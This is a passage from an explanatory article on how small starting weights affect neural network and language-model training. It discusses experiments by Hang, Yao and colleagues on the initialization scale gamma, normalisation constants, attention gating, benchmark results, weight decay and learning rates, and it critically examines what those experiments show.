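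Weight decay mattered more than scale. Without it, accuracy stayed between 13% and 17% at every scale. The timing of the decay also mattered. In runs of 20,000 steps at 0.8 times the standard scale, accuracy was 15% with decay during only the first 5,000 steps, 93% with decay during only the next 5,000, and 91% with weaker decay throughout. This pattern did not hold for modular arithmetic. On a split of SCAN, where a network must turn commands into actions, the transformers failed under every decay schedule.

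The mechanism Yao and colleagues describe could explain why small weights didn't help here. Each of Ali's instructions rearranges all 16 symbols, so every instruction has the same uniform distribution of labels. Their embeddings should then receive the same early updates, like those of the memory instructions, even though the task follows a rule. If this conjecture is right, small starting weights should help more when some labels are more common for some instructions than for others.

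### Language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters

Hang, Yao and colleagues tested the idea in ordinary language-model training in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026). They compared γ = 0.5 with γ = 1 in models with 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 36 billion tokens of web text, Wikipedia, code and mathematics. At the largest model's width of 2,048, these values give the initial weights standard deviations of 0.022 and 0.00049, respectively.

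The smaller start lowered the validation loss at every model size, but the reduction shrank from about 0.05 at 0.1 billion parameters to only 0.003 at 1.5 billion. The loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct token), so lowering it by 0.05 raises the typical probability by about 5%, and lowering it by 0.003 raises it by about 0.3%. Hang and colleagues traced the shrinking gain to two parts of the standard architecture.

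The first is a constant in the normalisation layers. These layers are supposed to bring a signal back to a standard size by dividing it by

√(v + ε)

where v is the mean square of its coordinates and ε prevents division by zero. The usual ε is 10^−5. A signal whose coordinates have standard deviation d^−γ has v = d^−2γ, which gives the following sizes after normalisation at width 2,048:

| γ | v | Size with ε = 10^−5 | Size with ε = 10^−12 |
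|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9 × 10^−4 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.4 × 10^−7 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

At γ = 1, the usual ε is 42 times larger than v, so the layer no longer restores the signal to its standard size. Lowering ε to 10^−12 reduced the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 0.038 at γ = 1 but only 0.001 at γ = 0.5.

The second obstacle is the attention sink, in which language models put far too much attention on the first token. Each attention head must divide a total weight of 1 among the tokens available to it, even when none of them is useful. In the largest model, the average share on the first token was about 0.11 higher with γ = 1 than with γ = 0.5. Hang and colleagues added a gate that multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which can shrink the output when it isn't useful. With ε already at 10^−12, gating reduced the loss by about 0.047 at γ = 1 and 0.004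 at γ = 0.5.

These figures imply that the advantage of the small start grew from 0.003 to about 0.04 with the smaller constant, and to about 0.08 with the gate as well. Hang and colleagues estimate that the improvement is equivalent to making the model 79% larger. The gate adds about 150 million parameters to the largest model, but models with both starting scales had it, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them.

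They also trained two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, on 100 billion tokens. One had 1.5 billion parameters (0.25 billion active for each token) and the other had 3 billion (0.5 billion active). The gain was again weaker in the larger model until they made both changes.

Model size may not be the only reason the original gain shrank. All four ordinary models trained on the same 36 billion tokens, about 390 per parameter for the smallest and 24 for the largest, so the largest may have had less time to benefit. But the tests of ε and the gate compare models of equal size, so they are good evidence that both obstacles are real.

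### Does the gain come from reasoning?

With both changes in place, the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored as follows:

| Benchmark | What it tests | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | Science questions | 27.28 | 29.01 |
| TriviaQA | Recall of facts | 8.80 | 13.00 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 25.32 | 27.11 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 38.74 | 43.38 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 28.18 | 29.50 |
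| SocialIQA | Social situations | 40.17 | 40.22 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 2.70 | 7.60 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 6.00 | 10.00 |
| Printed average | | 22.47 | 24.98 |

The first printed average appears to be wrong. The eight scores for γ = 0.5 average 22.15, so the gain is 2.83 points instead of the reported 2.51.

Every score rose, but the table doesn't clearly support the claim that small weights mainly help reasoning. Mathematics scores improved, but so did the score on TriviaQA, which tests memory for facts. The TriviaQA gain was more than three times the gain on BBH, a set of mixed reasoning tasks. Several scores are also too low to be very informative. MMLU offers four choices per question, so guessing would give 25%. The gain on MATH500 was from 30 to 50 correct answers out of 500.

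Hang and colleagues also compared the two models' predictions on 4 billion validation tokens. Most tokens changed little or became slightly less predictable, while a minority became much more predictable. When they sorted the tokens by the two models' average loss, the largest gains were on fairly difficult tokens, not the very hardest. In one example, a short calculation about a quadratic function, the tokens that became more predictable were those that followed from earlier lines.

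They interpret this as better use of context. But almost any improvement to a language model could produce a similar pattern, because easy tokens leave little room to improve and the hardest are often unpredictable. A fairer test would compare the small-start model with a standard one trained for longer, until both had the same total loss. If the small-start model still did better on tokens that require inference, the case for a reasoning effect would be much stronger.

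At γ = 1, the rows of the weight matrices condensed into a few groups early in training and later spread out again, while at γ = 0.5 they never condensed. This links the language models to the smaller networks in earlier sections, but it doesn't show that condensation caused the higher scores.

### How small is too small

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input. If the starting weights are too small, the added part is negligible, so the network initially passes its input through almost unchanged. Hang and colleagues calculated the starting scale at which this happens by following the length of the signal through one layer.

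An embedding whose d coordinates have standard deviation d^−γ has a length of about d^(1/2−γ). Normalisation brings its coordinates to size 1 and its length to d^(1/2). Each random weight matrix then multiplies the length by about d^(1/2−γ), and the layer has two of them, so its output has a length of about d^(3/2−2γ). Dividing by the length of the embedding gives

(size of the update) / (size of the input) ≈ d^(1−γ)

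which is the width times the standard deviation of the weights. At width 2,048, this ratio is about 45 for γ = 0.5, 1 for γ = 1 and 0.02 for γ = 1.5. The ratios that Hang and colleagues measured followed the formula. The loss improved as γ rose from 0.5 to 1 and got worse beyond that.

The balance point of γ = 1 depends on shrinking the embeddings along with the other weights. If the embeddings kept the standard size, d^(−1/2), the balance point would be γ = 0.75 by the same calculation. Hang and colleagues recommend γ = 1 as a default, but a model whose embeddings are scaled differently may need another value.

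The tanh networks that recovered a function from about 21 examples started with a weight variance of 10^−20. In a transformer of width 2,048, that variance would mean a γ of about 3, and each layer's update would be about 2 × 10^−7 times the size of its input. Even the lowered normalisation constant of 10^−12 would be far larger than the signal's variance. The tanh networks could start this small because they had one hidden layer, no normalisation and no direct path from input to output. They also had to match their target almost exactly, so small traces of the starting weights mattered. A language model never fits its data that closely, so removing those traces would help it less.

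### Weight decay, learning rates and width

In an earlier study, *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025), who include much of the same team, reported larger gains in bigger models. They trained models with 0.9 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and models with 2.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the versions with smaller starting weights scored an average of 4.6 and 3.4 points higher, respectively, over 15 benchmarks. On GSM8K, the 0.9-billion-parameter model scored 40.2 with the smaller start, compared with 21.8 without it. But the versions with smaller starting weights also had ten times as much weight decay. The 2.4-billion-parameter model used γ = 0.58, which at its width of 3,200 is about half the standard scale.

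A grid of models with 180 million parameters, from the same paper, separates the two settings. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

| Weight decay | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| 0.1 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 35.4 | 35.5 | 35.2 |

At the standard scale, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1 added 3.3 points. Raising γ from 0.5 to 1 added half a point with a decay of 0.1 and lost 0.3 points with a decay of 1. With strong decay, the weights shrank to a similar total size whatever their starting scale. Most of the gain in the larger models could therefore have come from weight decay. *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (2025) also finds that weight decay limits how far the weights grow, although the starting scale still affected benchmark scores in its experiments.

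The 2026 experiments avoid the most obvious form of this problem by comparing starting scales directly, but their table of training settings doesn't list the weight decay. It gives one peak learning rate for each model size, from 6 × 10^−4 for the smallest to 2 × 10^−4 for the largest. Because Adam's steps don't shrink with the weights, using the same rate for both starts makes the early relative changes in the largest model about 45 times larger at γ = 1 than at the standard start. The standard start might do better at a higher rate. In the arithmetic task with γ = 0.5, higher learning rates within a certain range also pushed transformers towards the rule.

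Hang and colleagues report no runs with different seeds, so a difference of 0.003 could be chance. The advantage of about 0.08 after both changes is less likely to be. Even a real reduction in loss may not make a model more useful. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay during pretraining, and some with lower pretraining loss did worse on later tasks.

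Large models can also become unstable. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss jumped severely in a run with γ = 1 and strong decay, so in 2025 Hang and colleagues chose γ = 0.58 for their main model and added extra normalisation. The two runs still ended with almost equal average scores, 50.4 for γ = 1 and 50.9 for γ = 0.58.

Xu and colleagues recommend keeping γ fixed as networks get wider, because a fixed standard deviation can move a network from one training regime to another. The 2025 study supports this with models of up to 0.8 billion parameters. At the largest sizes, γ = 0.5 gave a lower loss than a fixed standard deviation of 0.02. But at the largest model's width of 1,920, γ = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.023, so most matrices started at almost the same scale under both rules. The difference in loss may have come from matrices with other input sizes, such as the embeddings,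 or from variation between runs.

The maximal update parametrisation, or muP, also sets the scale of the starting weights according to the width, but it adjusts each layer's learning rate too. It is meant to let engineers tune a narrow model and reuse the settings in a wide one. It keeps most matrices at γ = 0.5 and gives only the output layer the smaller scale of γ = 1. Hang and colleagues don't compare their rule with muP. A comparison that tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method would show how much of the gain comes from the small starting weights themselves.
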